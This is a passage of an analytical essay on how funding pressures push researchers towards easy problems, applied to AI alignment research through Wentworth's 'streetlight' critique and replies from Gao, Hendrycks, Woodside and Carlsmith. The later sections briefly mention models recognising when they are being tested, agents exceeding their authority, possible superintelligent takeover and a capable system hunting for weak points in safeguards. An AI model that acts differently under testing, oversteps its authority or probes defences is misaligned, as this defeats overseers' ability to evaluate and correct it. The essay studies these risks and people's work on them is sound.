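People can easily claim this in a survey, so a better test is to watch what they do when the pressure changes. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews evidence that academics depart further from their earlier work and produce more novel research after getting tenure. Pressure seems to have the opposite effect. Rejected junior applicants to the European Research Council who could apply again were less likely than successful applicants to produce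 novel papers. They seem to have learned from the rejection to choose safer topics.

Researchers who expect funders to punish risk are probably right. Azoulay and Greenblatt analysed 103,164 funding periods of R01 grants, the standard research grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways, such as how far scientists had moved from their earlier work and whether the results included both great successes and complete failures. The renewal rate for the riskiest tenth of grants was 4 to 11 percentage points lower than for the least risky tenth, depending on the measure.

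Among the grants that NIH renewed, the riskier ones went on to produce papers that patents cited more often. This suggests that NIH set too high a bar for risky projects, although the data are observational, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Some caution about risky work is still reasonable, because a funder should try to filter out projects that will fail.

### What happened when funders waited longer

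*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; journal version 2011) compared funding from NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). An NIH R01 grant typically paid for a particular project for three to five years, and the money stopped if NIH didn't renew it. HHMI described its approach as funding "people, not projects". It usually appointed scientists for five years, reviewed them leniently the first time and phased out support over two years if it didn't renew their appointments.

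HHMI picks scientists who are already outstanding, so simply comparing them with other scientists would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. The prize winners had passed a similar selection but needed other grants, especially from NIH, to continue their research. They estimated each scientist's probability of an HHMI appointment, p, from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and other characteristics. They dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group, leaving 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners.

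They then weighted the prize winners in proportion to p/(1 − p), so a winner with a probability of 0.5 counted nine times as much as one with 0.1. This made the comparison group resemble the HHMI scientists. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | +55% |
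| Papers among the 1% most cited | +97% |
| Papers that did worse than any the scientist had written before | +31% to +37% |

The estimate for failures comes from a weaker comparison that doesn't subtract earlier output. It is still useful, because if HHMI had merely picked better scientists, we wouldn't expect them to fail more often. More failures and more successes together suggest that the scientists took greater risks. Their papers also covered newer topics and overlapped less with their own earlier work.

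For the first three years, the two groups published at about the same rate. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a funder who had judged the programme after three would have seen no benefit. The New Zealand study may also have ended too early to show one.

The selection panel may have recognised people who were about to branch out anyway. HHMI scientists also had large budgets and didn't publish more papers per dollar. The results may not apply to less exceptional scientists. HHMI also provides detailed feedback from leading researchers, which would be hard to offer to everyone. The study measures success by citations, so it can't show whether the scientists moved to more important problems.

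Franzoni and Veugelers point out that nobody knows which part of HHMI's approach made the difference. Longer grants alone probably don't explain it. In Myers and Tham's experiment, longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. Realistic changes in a grant's size or length shifted the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, and the average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year. European Research Council grants had no significant effect on the novelty of senior recipients' work, and the benefit for junior recipients came partly from unsuccessful applicants becoming more cautious.

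Lotteries could reduce the pressure at an earlier stage. At Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same scores. The average success rate was 21.4%. Drawing lots among good proposals would avoid this penalty. The British Academy does this for its small research grants, and the number of applicants has risen by about 70%, with around 60% passing the quality threshold. The lottery hasn't deterred applicants, but these figures don't show whether it leads them to choose harder problems.

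### How the conditions affect one another

Rewarding visible results leads to more false finds, because careless work is faster, and false finds attract more researchers. Suppose a first find in the area with a 30% chance of containing a long series of discoveries raises the value of another year there to 0.5. If each researcher also produces 0.2 false finds a year, an early find means only a 60% chance that the series exists, so another year is worth only 0.3. If the series doesn't exist and ten people arrive, they will announce about two more false finds a year, which makes the area look even more promising.

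Competition leads researchers to spread out, but giving credit only to the first finder also penalises anyone who takes time to check their results. A funder who uses competition to reduce crowding may therefore get more false findings.

Better measurement also has mixed effects. With the values used earlier, a researcher will prefer the hard area if true value makes up more than 58% of their pay, and testing every find lowers that threshold to 29%. But funders rely more on a measure they trust. If true value falls from 60% of the researcher's pay to 25% because testing has led funders to trust the count of finds, the researcher will move from the hard area to the easy one, even though the field produces fewer false finds.

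It makes sense to start with negative controls because false finds distort the answers to the other questions. Even if the controls make the count reliable, funders should keep some jobs that don't depend on the count.

### Leaving the easy area too soon

Funders can also make the opposite error by sending people into areas where they get no feedback. Someone who rarely finds anything has few chances to notice a mistake and may be wrong for years. Suppose researchers in the hard area make such a mistake once every five years on average, and all further work is worthless until somebody notices.

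| Ten researcher-years in one area | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Hard area, no wrong turns | 44% |
| Hard area, with a yearly review that catches every wrong turn | 42% |
| Easy area | 30% |
| Hard area, nobody notices wrong turns | 22% |

Without feedback, the hard area becomes worse than the easy one. Even one wrong turn per decade would remove nearly all of the hard area's advantage. Funders can stop counting results and still ask experts to criticise the work every year, much as HHMI combined freedom with detailed feedback.

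Moving to a new field puts researchers at a disadvantage even when feedback is good. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a "pivot penalty", in which scientists' new research has less impact the further they move from their earlier work. According to FQxI's *Risky Business*, just over 7% of papers by veterans of a discipline are among the 5% most cited, compared with 2% of papers by newcomers. If each of these highly cited papers counts as one find, a newcomer's finds would have to be about 3.5 times as valuable as a veteran's to justify the move. This is only a rough guide, since citations aren't the same as value and newcomers learn.

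The biologist Brandon Ogbunu objects in the same article that all foundational work comes from people who changed direction, and he mentions *The Origin of Species*. His examples are successes that people remember, so they show that changing direction can succeed enormously, but not how often it succeeds.

A smaller step may be safer. In a study that Franzoni and Veugelers cite, the most highly cited papers combined mostly conventional sources with a few unusual ones. *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation in which language models play the researchers, gives a similar result. Cautious explorers did better than bold ones. Worlds with many bold explorers started out more diverse but ended up less diverse, because bold explorers dropped out more often. Simulated scientists are weak evidence about real ones, but a funder who encourages exploration should still plan how to keep explorers employed.

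### Will a tool built in the easy area work in the hard one?

People who stay in the easy area to build tools need a reason to expect the tools to work in the harder one. A comment on 4gravitons's post suggests asking whether the work depends on the feature that differs between the two areas. Many of the physicists' questions about what happens locally don't depend on it, but questions about the universe as a whole do.

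A toolmaker can often check this by experiment. Someone who builds night-vision goggles under a streetlight can gradually dim the light and see whether the goggles still work. If it isn't clear how the areas differ, the toolmaker can take an early version into the hard area and try it on something whose location is already known.

To be worth building, a tool needs a fairly high chance of carrying over to the hard area. Suppose it takes two of the searcher's ten years to build and, if it carries over, doubles the hard area's detection rate from 0.1 to 0.2. The searcher's chance of success in the remaining eight years is 68% if the tool carries over and 51% if it doesn't. Without building the tool, the chance is 59% over the full ten years, so the tool is worth building only if it has more than a 44% chance of carrying over. A toolmaker who can't say how the two areas differ has little basis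 for an estimate that high.

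## Is alignment research making this error?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth claimed that the large majority of people in his own field, AI safety, search like the drunk, working on easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. He blamed this partly on who stays in the field and partly on what people do when they meet a hard problem.

Wentworth's story about who stays in alignment research follows two newcomers, each with a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it. He gets some toy results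 and feels he is making progress, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because anyone can see that he has results, though nobody can easily measure what they do for humanity's survival. Wentworth thinks something similar happens to ideas inside AI companies, where a chief executive who wants to win the race and also needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt the theory most compatible with racing.

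A third newcomer, Carol, illustrates the other mechanism, which Wentworth calls flinching. While studying Alice's problem, she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She justifies this afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and declare the problem impossible without it, or hope that near-term AI systems will deal with the hard part. According to Wentworth, a workshop in which people had to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt apparently reproduced very reliably the habit of adding assumptions.

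Neither mechanism shows that the field is making an error. Wentworth assumes that it is and refers readers to other essays for the case. He also allows that the easy things may be the right ones to work on. This concession matters because the filter that removes Alice would fill the field with easy work whether or not it was the best choice, so the amount of easy work isn't evidence either way. Flinching is also hard to test, because if people who flinch can always find a new rationalisation, as he says, any defence of easy work can be dismissed as a rationalisation.

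### What other researchers replied

LessWrong, the forum that hosts the debate, lets members review older essays. One reviewer gave Wentworth's essay a negative score and said that much of what he calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

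The point about tractability holds only until the easy area is no longer the better place to search, which took about a year and a half in the two-area example. Alignment researchers have been working for much longer, but their easy area is also much larger, and the reviewer doesn't estimate how much of it remains unsearched.

Another researcher objected to the story's premise that Alice is right to give up. Theoretical objections to a method usually show only that it can fail in the worst case. They don't rule out that a messy combination of methods could work. If Alice stopped at the first apparent obstacle, the field lost someone who should have stayed, and her departure is weak evidence that the problem was hopeless.

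Leo Gao, who works on alignment, agreed that most mainstream alignment research is streetlighting but denied that this meant the whole field had gone wrong. By his estimate, at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, are useless for building general AI, yet AI capabilities have advanced alarmingly fast. He argued that most work in any field is poor, so examples of poor work and bad incentives can't show that nobody is doing good work. Wentworth answered that the most popular alignment work is among the poor work. Gao replied that this had been true of capabilities research as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed when the paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, came out.

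His reply answers the charge about popularity well. But the comparison is incomplete, because capabilities researchers eventually found out who had been right. Larger models visibly worked and earned money, and a failed model cost only the money spent on it. If alignment researchers choose the wrong methods, they may find out from a failure that nobody can undo.

One commenter was half-tempted to turn the accusation around and call all mathematical theory about ideal agents streetlighting, though they didn't fully endorse the thought, because such theories are seldom tested by experiments that could refute them and can look rigorous while assuming away the messy details of real AI systems. Physicists, whom Wentworth wants to recruit, make progress partly because they can use experiments to rule out theories. Where they can't, as in string theory, they argue for decades.

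This objection confuses producing theorems with recognising useful ones. Theorems may come quickly, but an area is easy only if people can also recognise a find, and it is hard to tell which theorems matter for alignment. Theory is therefore hard, though researchers can easily mistake it for an easy area. That is a good argument for testing theories early, but it doesn't show that theorists avoid difficulty.

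Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had more reason than most to side with Wentworth. He helped to organise ILIAD, a theory conference that the essay praises, and he thinks that mathematical work on alignment is neglected and may be crucial. Still, he called blanket dismissals of the mainstream silly, because in many possible futures theory comes too late or fails while mainstream methods succeed. His examples of valuable mainstream work included debate, demonstrations of dangerous behaviour that influence policy, and sparse autoencoders. The last example looks weaker now, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders lower priority the following year after they performed worse than simpler tools. However, the team learned this by experiment, and defenders of mainstream work emphasise this ability to test ideas as its strength.

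Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside make a more general case for tractable research. They argue that people who start from a hypothetical superintelligence get almost no feedback and rule out useful measures just because these wouldn't make such a system perfectly safe. They recommend working at the edge between order and chaos, for example by inventing a metric for a problem nobody can yet measure. They also treat safety as a matter of degree, so they consider going from 99.9% to 99.99% safe highly valuable.

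Such an improvement would raise a system's chance of getting through 1,000 independent situations, each of which could bring a fatal failure, from 37% to 90%. Over 10,000 situations, the improved system's chance falls to 37%. Reliability therefore has to keep improving as people use AI systems more, which Hendrycks and Woodside accept. This calculation assumes that failures are random. A capable system that looks for the one weak point would find it much sooner than by chance, unless the defences improve as fast as the system does.

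### Could experiments open up the hard area?

The most developed defence of empirical work is that it makes tools for later research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that people may not need to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could build AI systems that do alignment research safely and at least as well as the best human experts, then use those systems to do the rest.

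Carlsmith's argument depends on how people check results. They can check experimental research by predicting what further experiments will show, but they can check what he calls conceptual research only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement on that kind of research. Work isn't conceptual in his sense just because it takes deep thought. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough in the usual sense, but physicists could test its predictions.

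Much alignment research is experimental, so Carlsmith expects people to automate that part first. The automated researchers could then run many experiments on how to supervise the conceptual part. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data and test whether physicists from other specialities can use the system to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who had missed the mistakes find them with AI help.

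In the two-area example, a tool that took two of the ten years to build and doubled the hard area's detection rate needed a 44% chance of carrying over to be worth building. Automation might raise the rate far more, and if it multiplied the rate by ten, a 17% chance would be enough. But if only three years were left in total, the tenfold tool would need a 43% chance, because building it would take two of them.

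Some critics say that no experiment can settle the most important question, whether a superintelligence would take over if it could. Carlsmith answers that people often predict untested behaviour with good reason. For example, before handing Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. But that confidence draws on long experience of people with the same kind of mind, including some who had knives, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent systems. Current models already sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

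In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, a critic argued that a person can usually confirm a flaw that an AI system finds in a paper, but has nothing to confirm when the system reports that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that capabilities research has the same problem, so companies have a strong incentive to solve it. However, he agreed with another commenter that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, because companies can ultimately judge it by revenue and try again after a failure. In that case, automation would hurt alignment research more by shortening the time available than it would help by making researchers more productive.

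The argument is a good reason to do a lot of empirical work now, but it isn't a reason to do only empirical work, and Carlsmith doesn't say it is. He assumes that a safe superintelligence will require a lot more conceptual research, and he is only cautiously optimistic that the automated researchers can be built without major conceptual advances. The August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers fits his expectation that they would do well where people can score the result, but the study didn't test whether that success carries over to conceptual research.

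### Disagreements about facts and about taste

Much of the dispute depends on factual questions. One is whether alignment has a single bottleneck that must be solved for other results to be worth anything. Wentworth assumes something close to that, while Hendrycks and Woodside think that many partial measures add up. Another is whether methods developed on today's systems will still work on much stronger ones. The methods in the automated researchers study carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, but a system much more capable than people could differ in more than size.

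The remaining factual question is how much time is left. The two sides are closer on this than they sound, because two of the critics accept that easy work can lead to the hard problems but object that it gets there too slowly. In his exchange with Gao, Wentworth said that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Another critic expected the field as it was in 2024 to solve the real problems by moving from one streetlight to the next, but only after a very long time.

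A short deadline doesn't by itself favour the hard area. With one year left in the two-area example, searching the easy area has a 12% chance of success and searching the hard one has a 7% chance. The deadline strengthens Wentworth's case only if discoveries in the easy area are worth little without a solution to the bottleneck. Someone who doubts that there is a bottleneck can accept his view of the deadline and still favour the easy area.

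Other disagreements are about taste. One reviewer thought most of the essay was someone who likes physics-style theory complaining about people who don't. A more favourable reviewer praised the account of flinching but disliked the idea that alignment research should aim at one big problem, because researchers with good judgement can also do great work by following their curiosity.

When people estimate how much of the field's work is useful, it is hard to separate fact from taste. One critic suggested, while joking that the figure needed a citation, that more than 90% of the money meant for preventing an AI catastrophe goes to people who don't even seriously claim that their research would do so. Someone else said that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew claimed to be working on the big problem, and that about 90% of them were doing work that looked good for it. The estimates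 differ partly because the two know different people, and probably also because they have different ideas of what useful work looks like.

Where nobody has data, a researcher's taste, or sense of what is promising, still gives some information about where the object probably is. Taste can be wrong, as it was for the experts who dismissed GPT-2, but researchers can test it by writing down their estimates and comparing them with later results.

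### Are the important problems the hard ones?

Some models recognise when they are being tested, which is some reason to think that serious faults can escape detection. But the incidents in which agents exceeded their authority show that people can detect some serious faults in time. Nobody has measured how steeply a problem's importance rises with its difficulty, so it is unclear whether alignment researchers should start with the hardest problems.

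A more specific reason to doubt the value of some easy work is that it may speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. *What just happened?*, an August 2026 essay by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI capabilities. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, people who saw themselves as working on alignment first helped scale up language models and then trained them with human feedback. OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, attracted several alignment researchers. One argument for the project was that a model that can look things up would be more honest. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

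If this history is right, quickly visible results made some alignment problems both easy and risky to work on. For example, researchers and customers could both see quickly whether human feedback had made a model more helpful.

Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work on training with human feedback, disputes that it mattered so much. In passages quoted in *What just happened?*, he argues that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He adds that holding back would have left easy improvements unmade, and that companies would later have made them all at once, which could have led to a faster and more dangerous jump.

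The essay counters the claim about ChatGPT with OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. The finding is relevant to Christiano's claim only if the larger model had also learned from good examples, as the essay says it had. Beth Barnes, another researcher, suspects that the smaller model had adapted to the particular people who rated it.

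The essay has a stronger reply to the argument about stored-up progress. People applied that argument to whichever part of AI development they worked on, and assumed that some other part would stay slow. If safety-minded people speed up algorithms, investment and the supply of researchers, little remains that could slow progress later. Each person's argument can be plausible on its own, but together these people remove the limits their arguments depend on.

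Carlsmith thinks that people worried about safety shouldn't restrict themselves much on these grounds. Companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers add relatively little, and a meaningful safety benefit can easily outweigh it. But even a small acceleration affects everyone working against the same deadline. In a field of 1,000 alignment researchers, losing one day means losing about 2.7 researcher-years. A project that takes one researcher-year and brings the deadline forward by a day must therefore be worth almost four ordinary researcher-years to break even. If a company would have done the same work just as soon without the project, no time is lost. The dispute is mostly about which of these cases is closer to the truth, and nobody can observe how the past ten years would have gone otherwise.

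*What just happened?* doesn't claim to be confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, and its author retracted an accusation that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had been unwilling to hold back the scaling laws paper. The essay makes a good case that alignment researchers helped build these products, but its case that the products would otherwise have come much later is weaker.

Researchers can also choose easy problems without this side effect. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend measuring a safety method's effect on general ability as well as on safety. Their example is anomaly detection, in which an image classifier must notice inputs unlike those it learned from. Classifiers that recognise ordinary images better also tend to detect anomalies better, so a higher detection score may only mean that the classifier is more capable. Their trend line suggests that even a classifier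 that was perfect on ordinary images would score only about 88% on detection, where guessing scores 50%. Research that raises detection above the line improves safety in particular. Hendrycks and Woodside add that almost no paper on resisting deliberately misleading inputs has improved general accuracy. The side effects are therefore a reason to be selective about easy work, and they count most against methods that mainly make a product more useful.

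### Have false finds passed for progress?

Alignment research meets this condition, as the good scores for sparse autoencoders and several safety benchmarks show. Of the four conditions, this one has the most direct evidence in the field.

These errors count against particular methods of evaluation more than against the easy area as a whole. The researchers who corrected them were also doing experiments, and theoretical work can be wrong too. Hendrycks and Woodside recall Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, which passed peer review and went unchallenged for years before somebody found the flaw. Mathematicians agree on what a proof is, but people doing conceptual work on alignment often don't agree even on what would count as a mistake, so false findings may be just as common there and last longer.

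### Is the easy area overcrowded?

Critics who say that too many people do mainstream work rely largely on impressions. One participant in the debate had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years, and thought that the vast majority did tractable and comfortable work. Another argued that the field should ask where an additional researcher would do the most good, and that the answer is now theory because it is far more neglected. That is the right question, but neglect alone doesn't show that theory is the answer, since an area can have few researchers because there is little to find.

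Headcounts by topic would be better evidence than impressions, but they couldn't establish whether alignment research is making this error. Suppose 900 researchers spend a year in the easy area and 100 in the hard one. The detection rates are the same as in the two-area example, but both areas are many times larger and have proportionally more to find.

| Size of both areas, compared with the two-area example | Value of one more year in the easy area | Value of one more year in the hard area |
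|---|---|---|
| 300 times | 0.033 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 times | 0.096 | 0.069 |

With the smaller areas, the next researcher should go to the hard one, where a year of work is worth twice as much. With the larger areas, the easy one is still the better choice, even though it already has nine times as many people. Headcount alone therefore can't determine where the next researcher should go, because the answer also depends on how much there is to find.

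Counts by topic also depend on how topics are labeled. Gao offered interpretability as an example of promising mainstream work, and Wentworth replied that he didn't usually count it as mainstream. Reclassifying one such topic could change the totals a lot. Funding figures have a further problem because experiments need computers and theory mostly doesn't, so an experimental topic can take a large share of the money with a modest share of the people.

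A more useful figure would be the number of confirmed finds per researcher over time. If it falls steeply in one topic but stays steady in others, that topic is probably crowded. Overcrowding in the field as a whole is plausible but unproven. The case for it is strongest for problems that public benchmarks can score, because AI agents can now search for solutions at about $4 an hour.

### Do rewards bend the choice of problem?

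Even people who dislike Wentworth's essay accept part of this charge. The reviewer who defended prioritising by tractability also wrote that AI companies certainly have incentives to think alignment is easy. A physics student who wanted to enter the field knew of only one route, applying to MATS, and it seemed likely to lead to streetlight research.

Alice and Bob had only a few months, and short grants make the filter harsher. In the earlier example with 100 researchers, dismissing everyone without a visible result after five years reduced the hard area's share from 50% to 27%. If a funder applies the same rule after six months instead, the share falls to 18%.

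One group's experience suggests that restraint can also hurt those who practice it. In a comment on *What just happened?*, a member of the research group ACS recalls that in early 2023 the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down intermediate thoughts. It published none of this and worked on theory instead. The commenter believes that pursuing those ideas might have helped the group grow and made its members richer and more famous. Instead, the group had trouble keeping people and getting funding. This is one member's account, and funders may have had other reasons, but it fits the general point that people rarely get credit for steps they decided not to take.

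Not all rewards encourage easy work. One defender of the field says that researchers gain respect by describing important new difficulties or by giving new arguments that a problem is hard. That may well be true, but it rewards people for finding hard problems rather than for spending years on them. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that rewards push alignment research towards easier problems, although nobody has measured how many researchers would have chosen different problems without those rewards.

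Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can make progress on the hard problems, roughly at the level of a physicist with a doctorate and some research experience, and letting them form a community largely separate from the present field. Recruiting them makes sense if such people exist. Someone whose detection rate in the hard area is 0.2 instead of 0.1 would add 0.14 there in the first year, almost as much as the 0.15 that anyone adds in the easy area, and would more often have something to show a funder. But physicists may not keep their advantage in a field where they can't run the decisive experiment.

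Separation is riskier. It would protect the newcomers from a culture that rewards quick results, but it would also cut them off from many of the people most likely to tell them they had taken a wrong turn. In the earlier calculation, unnoticed wrong turns halved the chance of success in the hard area. A separate community would therefore need outside critics who know the experimental work and have no stake in the theory.
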